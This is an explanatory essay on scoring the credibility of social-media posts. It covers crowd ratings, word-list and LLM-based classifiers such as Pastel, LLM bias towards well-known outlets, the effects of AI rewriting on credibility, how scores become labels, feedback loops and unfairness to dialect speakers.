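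This result is encouraging for crowd ratings, but matching experts who often disagree with each other is a modest standard. The articles the workers rated also included a substantial share of false claims. CREDBANK's raters saw almost none, so we can't tell from their ratings whether they would have recognised falsehoods.

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from experiments in 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large gap known as discernment. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a true story would be higher than one of a false story about 79% of the time.

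Participants were also better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. This lean towards doubt contrasts with CREDBANK's raters, who leaned strongly towards belief. The different mix of stories may explain the difference, since participants in an experiment on false news have reason to be suspicious.

People in these experiments could use their own knowledge and their sense of what is plausible. A program that reads only the wording of posts has neither. It may predict the crowd's ratings, and the crowd's ratings may track the truth, without the program tracking the truth at all. If the correlation between wording and belief is a, and the correlation between belief and truth is b, the correlation between wording and truth can be anywhere between:

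ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose the correlation between a post's wording and the crowd's credibility ratings is 0.5, and the correlation between those ratings and truth is 0.6 (both invented numbers). The correlation between wording and truth could then be anything from −0.39 to 0.99. If wording were related to truth only through perceived credibility, the correlation would be 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30, and wording would explain 9% of the variation in truth. The crowd's ratings can't show where in that range the true figure lies, so researchers have to check the wording score against fact-checkers' verdicts.

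### Careful witnesses and confident falsehoods

Even a fairly good score would make many mistakes, because most events that people discuss are real. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are false. If a score separated true from false by 1.12 standard deviations, as people did in Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis, and a platform put its cut-off halfway between the two groups, it would flag 36 of the 50 false reports. It would also flag about 274 true ones, so nearly nine in ten warnings would be on true reports. A stricter cut-off would flag fewer true reports but miss more false ones.

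Early eyewitness reports are among the posts most likely to get an undeserved warning. Witnesses often have only part of the story, and honest ones lower their score by saying so. Other people then ask for proof or dispute the details, which lowers the score further. A warning could slow the spread of the first accurate account of an accident or attack, and could lead witnesses to leave out doubts that readers need to know about.

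A false report that sounds assured may get no warning. It may come from someone sincerely mistaken, as with the number of people on the Germanwings plane, or from someone who knows how accurate reports usually sound. Blair's invented stories sounded enough like accurate reports to be published in The New York Times. Grieve and Woodfield could compare his real and fake articles only because the newspaper had already checked his reporting.

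## Do large language models judge credibility better than word lists?

A word list can't show what a hedge applies to. A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It processes a hedge together with the words around it, so researchers can ask it whether the writer of a post doubts the event.

Questions can also cover things that no word list captures, such as whether an article supports its claims. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals*, built a system called Pastel that asks a language model 19 such questions and combines the answers to classify the article as misinformation or not. Pastel therefore predicts veracity, not perceived credibility, although the same questions could be used to score either.

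### Nineteen questions about each article

Most of the 19 signals come from the W3C Credible Web Community Group. A "yes" on any of them counts against the article. Some concern tone, such as sensationalism, insults or repeated exclamation marks, and others concern missing support, such as a lack of evidence or a failure to cite experts.

The model was LLaMa2-Platypus-70B, a version of Meta's Llama 2, prompted to act as an unbiased "news verification assistant". It received an article's title and text with one question, such as "Does this article make claims about correlation and causation?", and could answer yes, no or unsure. Each question was asked separately, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

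The simplest way to combine the answers is a majority vote, in which ten or more "yes" answers would mean misinformation, but this gives weak signals as much influence as strong ones. It also counts overlapping signals twice, since a lurid headline could trigger both "clickbait" and "sensationalism". Researchers usually solve this by learning how much weight to give each signal from articles that people have labelled true or false. Leite and colleagues instead used weak supervision, which needs no labelled articles and estimates how reliable each signal is from how often the signals agree with one another.

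Here is a small example with invented numbers. Suppose there are three signals: no sources, sensational tone and misspellings. Across many articles, "no sources" and "sensational tone" give the same answer 74% of the time, "no sources" and "misspellings" 58%, and "sensational tone" and "misspellings" 56%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 puts chance agreement at zero and gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. If half the articles are false, the signals make mistakes independently, and each is equally accurate on true and false articles, the accuracy of "no sources" is:

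(1 + √(0.48 × 0.16 ÷ 0.12)) ÷ 2 = 90%

The same method gives 80% for sensational tone and 60% for misspellings. "No sources" is the most accurate because it agrees most with the other two.

Now take an article that cites its sources but has a sensational tone and misspellings. A majority vote would call it misinformation, two to one. With the estimated accuracies, the odds that it is false are:

(0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.67

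Odds of 0.67 mean a 40% chance, so the article passes. For this step, Pastel uses software called Snorkel, which fits a more general model that can allow for overlapping signals and treats "unsure" as an abstention.

Agreement among signals is good evidence of accuracy only if they don't share mistakes. In Pastel, a single language model gives all 19 answers. If it associates an outlet or a topic with falsehood, it could wrongly answer "yes" to several questions, and the software could treat that agreement as a sign of reliability.

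### How well does Pastel work?

Leite and colleagues tested Pastel on four collections of news articles, two mainly about politics (PolitiFact and FakeNewsAMT) and two about entertainment (GossipCop and Celebrity). They measured success with the macro F1 score, which has a maximum of 1. It combines precision and recall for each class, then averages the two scores so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.

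| Method | Learns from labelled articles? | PolitiFact | GossipCop | FakeNewsAMT | Celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asking Llama 2 for a verdict** | No | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| **Pastel** | No | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| **RoBERTa** | Yes | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

On average, Pastel scored 38.3% higher than the same model did when asked directly whether the article contained misinformation. The Celebrity collection raises this average a lot, with a gain of 80% compared with about 26% on each of the others. Asking directly was a weak baseline on Celebrity, where it scored only 0.45, below the roughly 0.5 expected from random guessing.

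Pastel also reached 86.7% of the performance of RoBERTa, a much smaller language model trained on labelled articles from the same collection. RoBERTa did far worse when Leite and colleagues trained it on one collection and tested it on another. They report that Pastel scored 63% higher in that test, with 0.75 against 0.46. But the twelve results they publish for each system average 0.74 and 0.47, a lead of 57%.

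That robustness is probably also Pastel's main advantage over word lists. Mitra's model learned weights for particular words from a few months of events, whereas a question about missing evidence can apply to any story. But Leite and colleagues didn't test a word-count model. The nearest comparison is the earlier one by Kaufhold and colleagues, in which BERT did much better than hand-built features on single tweets.

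On average across the four collections, Pastel missed 32.8% of the false articles and flagged 10.8% of the true ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 articles were false, Pastel would flag 34 false articles and 103 true ones, so three in four flags would be wrong.

The false articles Pastel caught triggered an average of 7.57 signals, and the ones it missed triggered 0.91. Some difference is inevitable because Pastel bases its verdict on the signals, but the size of the gap suggests that the missed articles were not borderline cases and looked almost entirely credible by Pastel's 19 questions.

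### Which signals went with false articles?

For all 19 signals, the model's output was "yes" more often for false articles than for true ones. For 12 of them, the link with veracity was statistically significant in all four collections. The table lists these 12, and the first six had the strongest links. The last column gives the average change in Pastel's score when Leite and colleagues removed each signal, so a negative number means the signal had improved the score.

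| Signal | Share of caught false articles with the signal | Change when removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Cites no documents or studies** | 73% | −1.1% |
| **Title doesn't match the text** | 57% | −0.7% |
| **Gives no evidence** | 56% | +0.4% |
| **Sensationalism** | 69% | −0.9% |
| **Cites no experts** | 55% | 0.0% |
| **No other reputable outlet reported it** | 78% | +0.2% |
| **Emotional language** | 52% | +0.4% |
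| **Clickbait title** | 29% | −0.2% |
| **Cites low-credibility sources** | 25% | −0.1% |
| **Spelling or grammar errors** | 19% | −0.4% |
| **Claims that explicitly lack confirmation** | 32% | −0.1% |
| **Stereotypes about groups** | 26% | +0.2% |

Four of the six strongest signals concern sourcing, and only one, sensationalism, is mainly about tone. Removing the sensationalism signal reduced Pastel's performance more than removing any other signal except the one for missing documents.

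Emotional language had a weaker link with falsehood, and Pastel did slightly better without it. The improvement was largest on PolitiFact, at 1.6%. Emotional language probably repeats much of what the sensationalism signal captures, and accurate political news can be emotional too.

The signal closest to a hedge, "claims that explicitly lack confirmation", was linked to false articles in every collection, whereas the evidence on tentative words is mixed. The difference may come from asking about confirmation instead of counting tentative words, since a writer who says a treatment "may" help isn't necessarily passing on an unconfirmed report.

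One of Pastel's questions was whether other reputable outlets had reported the story, but the model received only the title and text, so some of its answers can't have come from the article. It still answered "unsure" less than 10% of the time on every signal, which Leite and colleagues interpret as possible overconfidence. It may have been guessing, or it may have recognised stories from its training data, since the collections are older than Llama 2. Neither guessing nor recognition would help with a new story.

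These results may not carry over to social-media posts. The articles in PolitiFact average about 2,600 tokens (words or parts of words), and even the short ones in FakeNewsAMT average 178. Most posts have no title to compare with the text and no room to cite a study. If the model answered that almost every post cites no documents, its strongest signal would no longer help distinguish more credible posts from less credible ones.

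### Do models judge the wording or the outlet?

Llama 2 is several generations old, and later models contain much more information about who publishes what. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) asked six newer models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, to rate 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. They compared the models' ratings with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites against fixed criteria.

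The models recognised 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They were less accurate on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini rated 32% of them unreliable. The models misjudged reliable right-leaning sites more often than other reliable sites. They often listed "trump" and "biden" among the homepage words that had led to an "unreliable" rating. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models treat legitimate right-leaning journalism as suspect because political terms appear alongside misinformation in the training data.

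The models did almost as well without the homepage. Gemini's F1 score was 0.78 with only a site's web address and 0.86 with the page, while GPT-4o mini's scores were 0.77 and 0.79. Agreement with experts is therefore poor evidence that a model has assessed the text. The models may still have used the page when they had it, because the page and the outlet's reputation could lead to the same answer.

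In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) separated the effect of an outlet's name from that of the article by showing models screenshots of the same articles under different mastheads. They asked whether each screenshot showed "a credible, trustworthy news source". In the model they studied most closely, the average probability of "yes" over "no" was about 99.8% under the name of The New York Times and 1% under that of the National Enquirer. Across the eight outlets, the ratings correlated at 0.88 with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news outlets, although eight outlets are too few for a precise estimate.

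Liao and Cao also wrote well-sourced and suspicious versions of the same facts, which differed only in markers of how well the writer knew those facts. These differences in wording mattered, but the outlet's identity had about 1.8 times as much influence, so a respected outlet could outweigh suspicious content. Their question may exaggerate the outlet's influence, since it is about the source rather than the claim.

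*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models by having them choose which of two stories had higher journalistic standards. The stories had the same meaning but were attributed to different outlets. Several models, especially the larger ones, consistently preferred certain outlets. This test can't show how much weight the models give to wording, because the stories differed in little besides the outlet's name. But in another test, which used real articles from a news aggregator, the models' choices also depended largely on the outlet.

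Liao and Cao reduced the outlet's influence with a prompt designed to counter it, but Khan and colleagues found that telling models to disregard the source was largely ineffective. A platform that wants a judgment of wording alone would do better to remove names and account handles before giving the post to the model.

Handles can also mislead a model that relies on reputation. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when Khan and colleagues gave the organization's name, but in only 53% when they gave its X handle. They warn that impostors could exploit such gaps. Most posts about breaking news come from people no model has information about, and none of these experiments tested how models judge such people.

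### Do models and people use the same criteria?

A model that scores perceived credibility needs to agree with ordinary readers, not experts. Loru and colleagues compared 50 people with a set of Gemini 2.0 agents on the same task. Each person or agent chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at a site's homepage and up to two articles, and decided whether the site was reliable.

People and the agents both put factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favoured transparency about who owned the site, which people rarely chose. People gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. Of the sites that people rated reliable, the agents called 77% unreliable.

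The comparison suggests that a model's credibility ratings are a poor substitute for a reader's, though it covers only 27 Italian sites, and the criteria people rank highest may not be the ones that affect their judgment. A platform could instead use a model to detect signals in posts, then learn from crowd ratings how much each signal matters to readers. This would resemble Mitra's method, except that the signals would come from questions put to the model instead of word counts.

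One of the study's researchers makes a stronger claim in Scientific American: "where a human judges, a model correlates". But a correlation is enough for a score of perceived credibility.

### What happens when AI rewrites the text?

A language model can also write or rewrite the posts that another model scores. In *Lost Before Translation* (February 2026), Ghafouri and Ferrara examined how text changes as AI systems pass it on. They told Gemini 3.0 Flash to share the important parts of a text with the next AI agent, then repeated the step 100 times with a fresh copy of the model each time.

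One experiment started with ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. The texts stated the same facts with different degrees of certainty, from "tentative observation" to "mathematical fact". On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the originals ranged from 2.4 to 7.2. After 100 steps, the hedged texts had become more assertive and the assertive ones less so, until all ten scored about 4.4. The variance between them had fallen by 98.5%.

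Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people to read one hedged and one assertive text and rate each from 1 to 7. Participants read either the original versions or versions that had gone through the 100 steps and a final rewrite for human readers.

| Rating | Hedged, original | Hedged, after AI | Assertive, original | Assertive, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Credible** | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
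| **Trust** | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| **Convincing** | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| **Appropriate confidence** | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| **Would share** | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |
| **Would use sweeteners** | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Credibility rose by 0.64 points for the hedged text and 0.90 for the assertive one. Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the effects on credibility, trust and persuasiveness as medium to large. Participants were also more willing to share the rewritten texts, but no more willing to use sweeteners.

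Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that readers saw the new versions as "more confidently written", but the assertive text had become less confident. A more likely explanation is that readers prefer moderate certainty to either extreme, as in some earlier research on persuasion.

The originals were unusually extreme, though, so almost any editing would have improved them. Few people would call a claim about sweeteners a "mathematical fact". The experiment also covers only one topic, and most posts won't be rewritten 100 times.

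The same process removed information that readers need to judge a claim. In another experiment, a 195-word news story about library renovations shrank to about 50 words. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details, of which an average of 8.8 remained. The city's name was always kept, but hedges and quotations tended to disappear within three steps. People who read the final version answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for those who read the original.

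The gain in credibility did not extend to personal posts. Participants also read two posts about changing jobs, one mildly emotional and one intense. Ratings of how genuine the posts seemed fell after the AI steps, from 5.25 to 3.72 for the mild post and from 6.02 to 4.74 for the intense one. An eyewitness who has AI polish a frightened post could therefore seem less sincere, even if the same polish would make a news summary more credible.

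Readers may not know when to allow for AI authorship. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people, who couldn't reliably distinguish AI-written text from human writing. This was true for all six models tested, including small ones that anyone can download.

Programs that detect false news by its style face a similar problem. Srba and colleagues note that false-news detectors lose accuracy on material unlike their training data. RoBERTa's score on FakeNewsAMT, for example, fell from 0.97 to about 0.5 when it was trained on a different collection. A false story that AI has rewritten in the style of a news agency is also unlike the false stories in older collections, because it would keep its false claim but lose the misspellings, capitals and lurid adjectives that a detector had learned to look for.

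### Why does a signal lose value when it is free to imitate?

In *How online misinformation works*, Marsili (2025) explains honest communication with costly signalling theory, from evolutionary biology. According to the theory, a signal stays reliable when the disadvantages of faking it are too great.

Producing a signal can be a burden. A peacock's large tail takes energy to grow and attracts predators, so only a fit bird can grow one and survive. A signaler can also be punished later, if others discover the deception. Some sparrows have markings that advertise their ability to win fights, and other sparrows attack or exclude a bird whose markings prove misleading.

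Human speech relies mostly on the second kind of cost. Marsili argues that confident speakers lose more than hesitant ones when they turn out to be wrong, so people who expect to be held to their words have a reason to match their confidence to their evidence. That reason is weaker on social media, where an anonymous account has little reputation to lose and people who repost a false claim can say they were only passing it on.

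AI lowers the first kind of cost. Writing a clear, measured and well-organised post used to take skill and time, which many people who spread rumours didn't have or didn't bother to spend. Suppose that 80% of accurate posts and 40% of false ones have careful wording, and that half of all posts are false (all invented numbers). The chance that a carefully worded post is accurate is then:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4) = 67%

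If AI raises the share of false posts with careful wording to 80%, the chance that a carefully worded post is true drops to 50%, and careful wording no longer helps readers tell true posts from false ones. If people who spread falsehoods use AI more than honest posters do and that share reaches 90%, the chance drops to 47%, which makes careful wording weak evidence that a post is false.

Readers may take time to notice the change, and until they do, careful wording will still make them believe a post, even if such wording no longer indicates whether the post is true. A score of perceived credibility could then remain accurate while warnings based on it stopped catching false claims.

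Leite and colleagues warn that people who spread misinformation could learn from Pastel which signals to avoid. A language model can remove Pastel's most useful signal in seconds by adding a plausible citation, because it checks only whether an article cites documents, not whether the documents exist or support the claim.

Other signals are still hard to fake. An account needs years to build a record of accurate reports, and a named witness who answers a reporter's questions risks being caught in a lie. A link is better evidence once someone has followed it and confirmed what it shows. Loth and colleagues recommend cryptographic provenance, a tamper-evident record of where content came from. Such a record would help readers trace a post to its source, but the source could still be wrong.

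## How would a credibility score become a label, and does that avoid ruling on truth?

A credibility score has no effect on readers until a platform decides how to use it. Mitra's thesis suggests several uses but doesn't set out the steps those uses would require. A platform would have to group posts, score each group, calibrate the score, choose a threshold, write the label and revise it as news comes in.

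### From score to label

The platform first has to decide which posts share a score. Srba and colleagues distinguish systems that assess single posts, accounts, whole events or entire media. Mitra's model assesses events, so every post about an event would get the same score. This is a problem when a story contains several claims. The Chapel Hill posts covered both the deaths, which were certain, and the disputed motive, so a single label would cast doubt on both.

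A correction can also end up in the same group as the rumour. A post saying that the Baylor kicker isn't dead contains the words "Baylor", "kicker" and "dead", so it would match the search for the rumour and get the same warning. Grouping posts by claim would help, but would leave the model fewer words to count.

After scoring each group, the platform would need to calibrate the score, which means adjusting it so that its percentages match what happens. If a calibrated score gives each of 100 events a 20% chance of being in the Low class, about 20 of them will be. To calibrate the score, the platform would take rated events that the model hasn't trained on, sort them by score and count how many in each band are Low.

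Mitra doesn't report a calibration test, but the predictions reconstructed earlier from the accuracy figures allow a rough one:

| Model's prediction | Events | Actually Low | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 72 | 13 | 18% |
| **Moderate** | 560 | 75 | 13% |
| **High** | 437 | 20 | 5% |
| **Perfect** | 308 | 1 | 0.3% |

When the model predicts Low, the event is only slightly more likely to be Low than when it predicts Moderate. With so few events, the difference could be due to chance.

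Calibration also determines what the label means. If the platform calibrates the score against crowd ratings, the score estimates the chance that people will doubt an event. If it calibrates the score against fact-checkers' verdicts, the score estimates the chance that a claim is false. A label based on that second score is a veracity label expressed as a probability, even if the platform calls it a credibility label.

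Next comes the threshold. Let p be the chance that a label is right, b the good that a right label does and c the harm that a wrong one does. Showing the label does more good than harm when:

p × b > (1 − p) × c

If a right label does as much good as a wrong one does harm, more than 50% of labels have to be right for labelling to do more good than harm overall. If only 18% are right, a right label would have to do about 4.6 times as much good as a wrong one does harm.

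The label's wording should match what the score was calibrated against. If that was crowd ratings, the label could read "Many people discussing this report are unsure of it" but not "This report may be false." The label should also show a time, because early doubts may disappear once officials confirm a story. To keep the label from repeatedly appearing and disappearing, the platform could add it when the chance of doubt rises above, for example, 60% and remove it only when the chance falls below 40%.

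### Five uses, from mildest to most intrusive

In the mildest use, the public doesn't see the score. Mitra suggests that a fact-checking system could highlight the least credible parts of an event's coverage, and that a news tool could do the same with eyewitness reports. *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2022) describes how Facebook has similarly used software to pick out claims and send them to independent fact-checkers.

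A platform could also prompt people before they share a post. Mitra imagines a small, easily dismissed notice to alert users when they are retweeting something others have questioned. Bhuiyan, Horning and colleagues (2021), in *NudgeCred*, tested a browser extension that adds credibility cues to news tweets, and some participants suggested putting such cues on the share button.

The third use is to show readers the signals and let them draw their own conclusions. Mitra's simplest version highlights every hedge in the replies to a tweet. Mitra hopes this would encourage readers to reflect without feeling that the system is challenging their views. But the published weights don't support treating hedges in replies as signs of low credibility, so the highlights could mislead readers. Srba and colleagues mention a broader version, an "information nutrition label" that would list several signals.

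A grade leaves less for readers to judge themselves. Georgia Tech's proposed app would show one for each event. NudgeCred, which Mitra helped design, has three grades, but it bases them on a tweet's source and replies, not its wording. A tweet from a mainstream outlet gets a green "Reliable" if nobody has asked questions in the replies and a yellow "Questionable" if somebody has. NudgeCred labels tweets from other outlets "Unreliable" and makes them less visible.

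The most intrusive use is to lower a post in the feed. Mitra suggests putting high-quality information before disputed information. Mitra also considers the opposite order, which would let more people check disputed claims, but objects that it would also give false claims more attention. Bhuiyan and colleagues describe nudges as preserving choice, and a reader can ignore a label or a prompt. A ranking is harder to ignore because people may never find out which posts they missed.

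### A thousand events

The accuracy a platform needs depends on the use. The table applies the model's results for the Low class, 17.9% precision and 11.8% recall, to 1,000 events. The first column assumes that 5.3% of events are Low, as Mitra's table of accuracy results implies. The second assumes 7.9%, which is the share in Mitra's list of classes and probably the correct figure.

| | If 5.3% are Low | If 7.9% are Low |
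|---|---|---|
| **Low events** | 53 | 79 |
| **Events flagged** | 35 | 52 |
| **Flagged correctly** | 6 | 9 |
| **Flagged wrongly** | 29 | 43 |
| **Low events missed** | 47 | 70 |

A set of 35 alerts that includes six Low events could be useful to fact-checkers, who would find about two if they picked 35 events at random. The 29 wrong alerts would take up their time, but readers would never see them. Fact-checkers would be no less likely than before to find the 47 missed events, as long as they kept looking for claims in other ways.

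Alerts can still do harm. Neumann and colleagues note that sending a claim to be checked needn't hurt anyone if the checking is accurate, but errors can compound when the checkers also make mistakes. They also warn that choosing claims by what interests the general public neglects rumours that matter only to a minority. A score based on the average rater's doubts could neglect those rumours too.

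The same output would be hard to defend as a public label. Twenty-nine events would get a warning they didn't deserve by the model's own standard, and thousands of people might see each warning. Most of the doubted events would get no warning, which readers might take as a sign that those events were credible.

Even the six correct labels wouldn't necessarily be on false reports, because "correct" here means only that fewer than 60% of raters were certain the event had happened. The labels are still useful to a fact-checker, since it is worth confirming a true story that people doubt. But a reader who sees the warning learns only that the report is in doubt, not whether it is true.

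### Does a credibility label avoid ruling on truth?

There are good practical reasons to think that such a label avoids ruling on truth. "Many people discussing this report are unsure of it" describes people's doubt, and it can be correct whether or not the report is true. Because doubt comes in degrees, the platform doesn't have to call a half-confirmed story true or false. It can also show the label before the facts are settled, without a verdict from a fact-checker or an official.

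Mitra also makes a philosophical argument, based partly on Hilary Putnam's internal realism, the view that truth is what people inside the world can rationally accept.

Mitra also draws on social epistemology, the study of how people gain knowledge from and with one another. This idea inspired CREDBANK's design, in which groups of raters judged events from what other people had posted. Mitra likens this to the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar's account of science, in which a claim becomes an accepted fact after other scientists replicate it, cite it and stop contesting it. On social media, Mitra argues, a similar process takes hours or even minutes.

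This explains why a group's judgment can count as evidence, but it doesn't make that judgment a substitute for truth. What people can *rationally* accept differs from what they happen to accept after reading a few tweets. Repeating a rumour also usually adds no new evidence, unlike replicating a scientific result.

The argument from internal realism applies to every kind of label. If nobody can see the world from outside, fact-checkers can't either, and their verdicts are also judgments about what it is rational to accept. That might be a reason for fact-checkers to be modest, but it isn't a reason to prefer credibility labels to veracity labels.

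The practical case is stronger because it rests on what the label claims, but a claim about people can be wrong too. With Mitra's model, "many people are unsure of this" would be false for 29 of the 35 labelled events, if "many" means that more than 40% of raters were less than certain. The platform would avoid ruling on whether the report was true, but it would usually be wrong about how many people were unsure of it.

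### Would readers take "low credibility" to mean "false"?

Many readers might take a "not credible" label as a ruling that a post is false, because people use the phrase as a polite way of calling something untrue. Mitra's model predicts perceived credibility, but in the thesis Mitra also suggests ordering feeds by "information quality" and says that an algorithm could "predict the level of accuracy". If Mitra uses the terms this loosely, people scrolling through a feed probably will too.

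A platform could make the label more specific. "People are asking when this photo was taken" is harder to mistake for a verdict than "Low credibility". Experiments have tested whether readers notice such differences. But Neumann and colleagues cite research in which warning labels made content seem less credible, so even a carefully worded label could reduce belief in a true report. This may be acceptable in the first hour after a crash, when readers have little evidence and should perhaps be less confident. It becomes harmful if readers still doubt the report after evidence supports it.

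### Who chooses the threshold?

A platform that leaves others to judge what is true still has to decide how much doubt deserves a warning. Small changes to that threshold matter. Seven of Mitra's ten examples of Low events would no longer be classed as Low if the cut-off were 50% certainty instead of 60%, including the Chapel Hill shooting and a story about the footballer Steven Gerrard. The platform also has to decide how to weigh a wrong warning against a missed one, and whose doubts to count. It could make these decisions in ways that favour its advertisers or a government.

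Deciding when to warn readers about a post is different from ruling on whether it is true. Weather forecasters choose how likely a storm must be before they issue a warning, but that choice doesn't settle whether the storm will come. A platform could publish its threshold and error rates, or show the percentage and let readers interpret it. Even then, it would still have to choose which posts get a percentage and how prominently to display it.

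### Could the label create the doubt it reports?

Showing readers a score that predicts belief can change the beliefs it predicts. If readers see that others doubt a report, some will doubt it too and say so in replies. The program then counts those replies and lowers the score again. The model would seem to have become more accurate, because the label had helped make its prediction come true.

*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) analyses a related loop, in which users see an AI's prediction about a post and earlier users' judgments, which the same AI has influenced. Whether users keep contributing independent evidence depends on how strong the AI's evidence is compared with their own impressions.

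Suppose that a label is right 70% of the time, a reader's own impression is right 60% of the time, and half of all reports are unsound (all invented numbers). The reader thinks a report is sound, but the label casts doubt on it. The odds that it is unsound are:

(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 1.56

This is a 61% chance, so the reader agrees with the label. Every other reader who reasons this way will too, whatever their own impression. A thousand doubtful replies would then contain no more evidence than the label did.

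The average user in the study gave the AI less weight than their own impression but more weight than the judgments of several other people. Some users discounted the AI, while others relied on it enough to set off this kind of cascade. In simulations, relying too much on a weak AI was especially harmful, which is a concern for a model with 17.9% precision.

The study's simulations suggest that a platform could weaken the loop by giving different users different AI signals, so that a single mistake doesn't reach everyone. It could also calculate the score only from posts written before the label appeared, but the score then wouldn't reflect new evidence, so the platform would need another way to decide when to remove the label. Or it could hide the label from a random tenth of users and count only their posts, though those users would still see replies from people who had seen the label.

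### Whose posts would the score mark down?

An eyewitness who has just seen something terrible may swear. In the published model for original posts, "goddam" has the most negative weight of any word (−0.69), and "awfulness" (−0.28) and "appalled" (−0.19) also have negative weights. Mitra explains the result for swearing by citing research in which tweets with swear words tended to express reactions rather than give information. But a witness can do both in one sentence, even if that pattern holds on average. Other words for distress, such as "mortified" (+0.35), have positive weights, so the model could score two equally shaken witnesses differently because of one word.

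The best-known evidence on people writing in a second language comes from programs that try to detect AI-written text. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven of these programs on essays written by people. According to Liang's later thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but were almost always right about essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

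Liang and colleagues attribute the errors to less varied wording, which makes each word easier for a program to predict. The problem persists in a newer test cited in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), in which sixteen systems flagged learners' essays more often.

However, *Style as a Confound* (2026) points out that such comparisons often mix language ability with topic and writing style. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found that the threshold for flagging a text can matter more than its dialect. At its default threshold, one detector wrongly flagged 46.5% of texts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, as AI-written. With the threshold set to catch 90% of AI-written text, it flagged none of the Hinglish texts, and formal essays and academic prose had the most false flags.

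A credibility score and an AI detector also measure different things. A writer with a smaller vocabulary would use fewer of the words that raise Mitra's score, such as "immaculate" and "intricate", but also fewer of those that lower it. The evidence from AI detectors is therefore a reason to test a credibility score on second-language writers, but it doesn't show which way the score would be biased.

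*DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) used grammatical rules to convert standard American English texts into 50 other varieties of English, then tested 16 disinformation detectors on them. For texts originally written by people, the detectors' F1 scores fell by 1.4% to 3.6%. Some language models that hadn't been trained for the task had drops of up to 27%. A lower F1 score can mean more missed falsehoods, more flags on true posts or both. The converted texts may also differ from what speakers of a dialect write.

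In one example, "A report said the 'cold weather causes the flu'" becomes "Dem ah say 'cold weather gi yuh flu'" in Jamaican Creole. A list of standard English evidentials would probably miss "Dem ah say", even though it attributes the claim to someone else just as "a report said" does.

Language models may recognise the phrase and still judge the writer less favourably for using dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compared the personal traits models associated with standard German, dialect, and standard German with about half the words randomly altered. For every trait except friendliness, the models were more biased against dialect than against the altered text, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the bias.

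Other evidence points in the opposite direction. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), researchers expected a model called Jev to be poorly calibrated on Indian English, but its calibration error (the gap between its confidence and how often it was right) was 0.063, the lowest of the 22 models tested. The median on seven other tasks was 0.157. The researchers caution that one test on one dialect can't establish that a model is fair.

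Better technology can't remove unfairness that comes from the raters, who may be prejudiced. If they find dialect speakers less believable, a model that predicts their ratings perfectly will give dialect speakers lower scores. Neumann and colleagues discuss "testimonial injustice", in which people's evidence gets less credibility than it deserves. A public label based on these scores could show everyone a warning that reflects some readers' prejudice.

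Scoring events instead of individual posts offers some protection, since one person's style hardly matters among thousands of posts. The protection is weaker when most posts come from one community, as they might after a fire in an immigrant neighbourhood. Neumann and colleagues recommend comparing error rates between groups, but it is often hard to tell which group a writer belongs to, and guessing raises ethical problems. Calibrating for one group can also hurt another. In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, labelled examples from one group of writers cut the rate of wrongful flags on that group from 68% to 42%, but using examples only from a second group raised the first group's rate to 72%.

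Veracity labels don't serve everyone equally either. Neumann and colleagues count about 136 fact-checking organisations per billion people in North America and 19 per billion in Asia. A wording score could in principle draw attention to rumours in places with few fact-checkers. Mitra's model couldn't do this without new data, because CREDBANK contains only tweets in English.

### What about false reports that sound certain?

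However accurate the score, a label that reports doubt has nothing to report when a false story convinces everyone.

A platform could use credibility labels for unsettled reports and veracity labels for claims that someone has checked. If it did, it should not give a post a positive grade just because nobody has expressed doubt about it. Under NudgeCred's rules, a false report from a mainstream outlet would get a green "Reliable" label until somebody asked a question in the replies. Without a grade, the report would at least not have the platform's endorsement.

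## How do readers respond to credibility labels compared with true/false labels?

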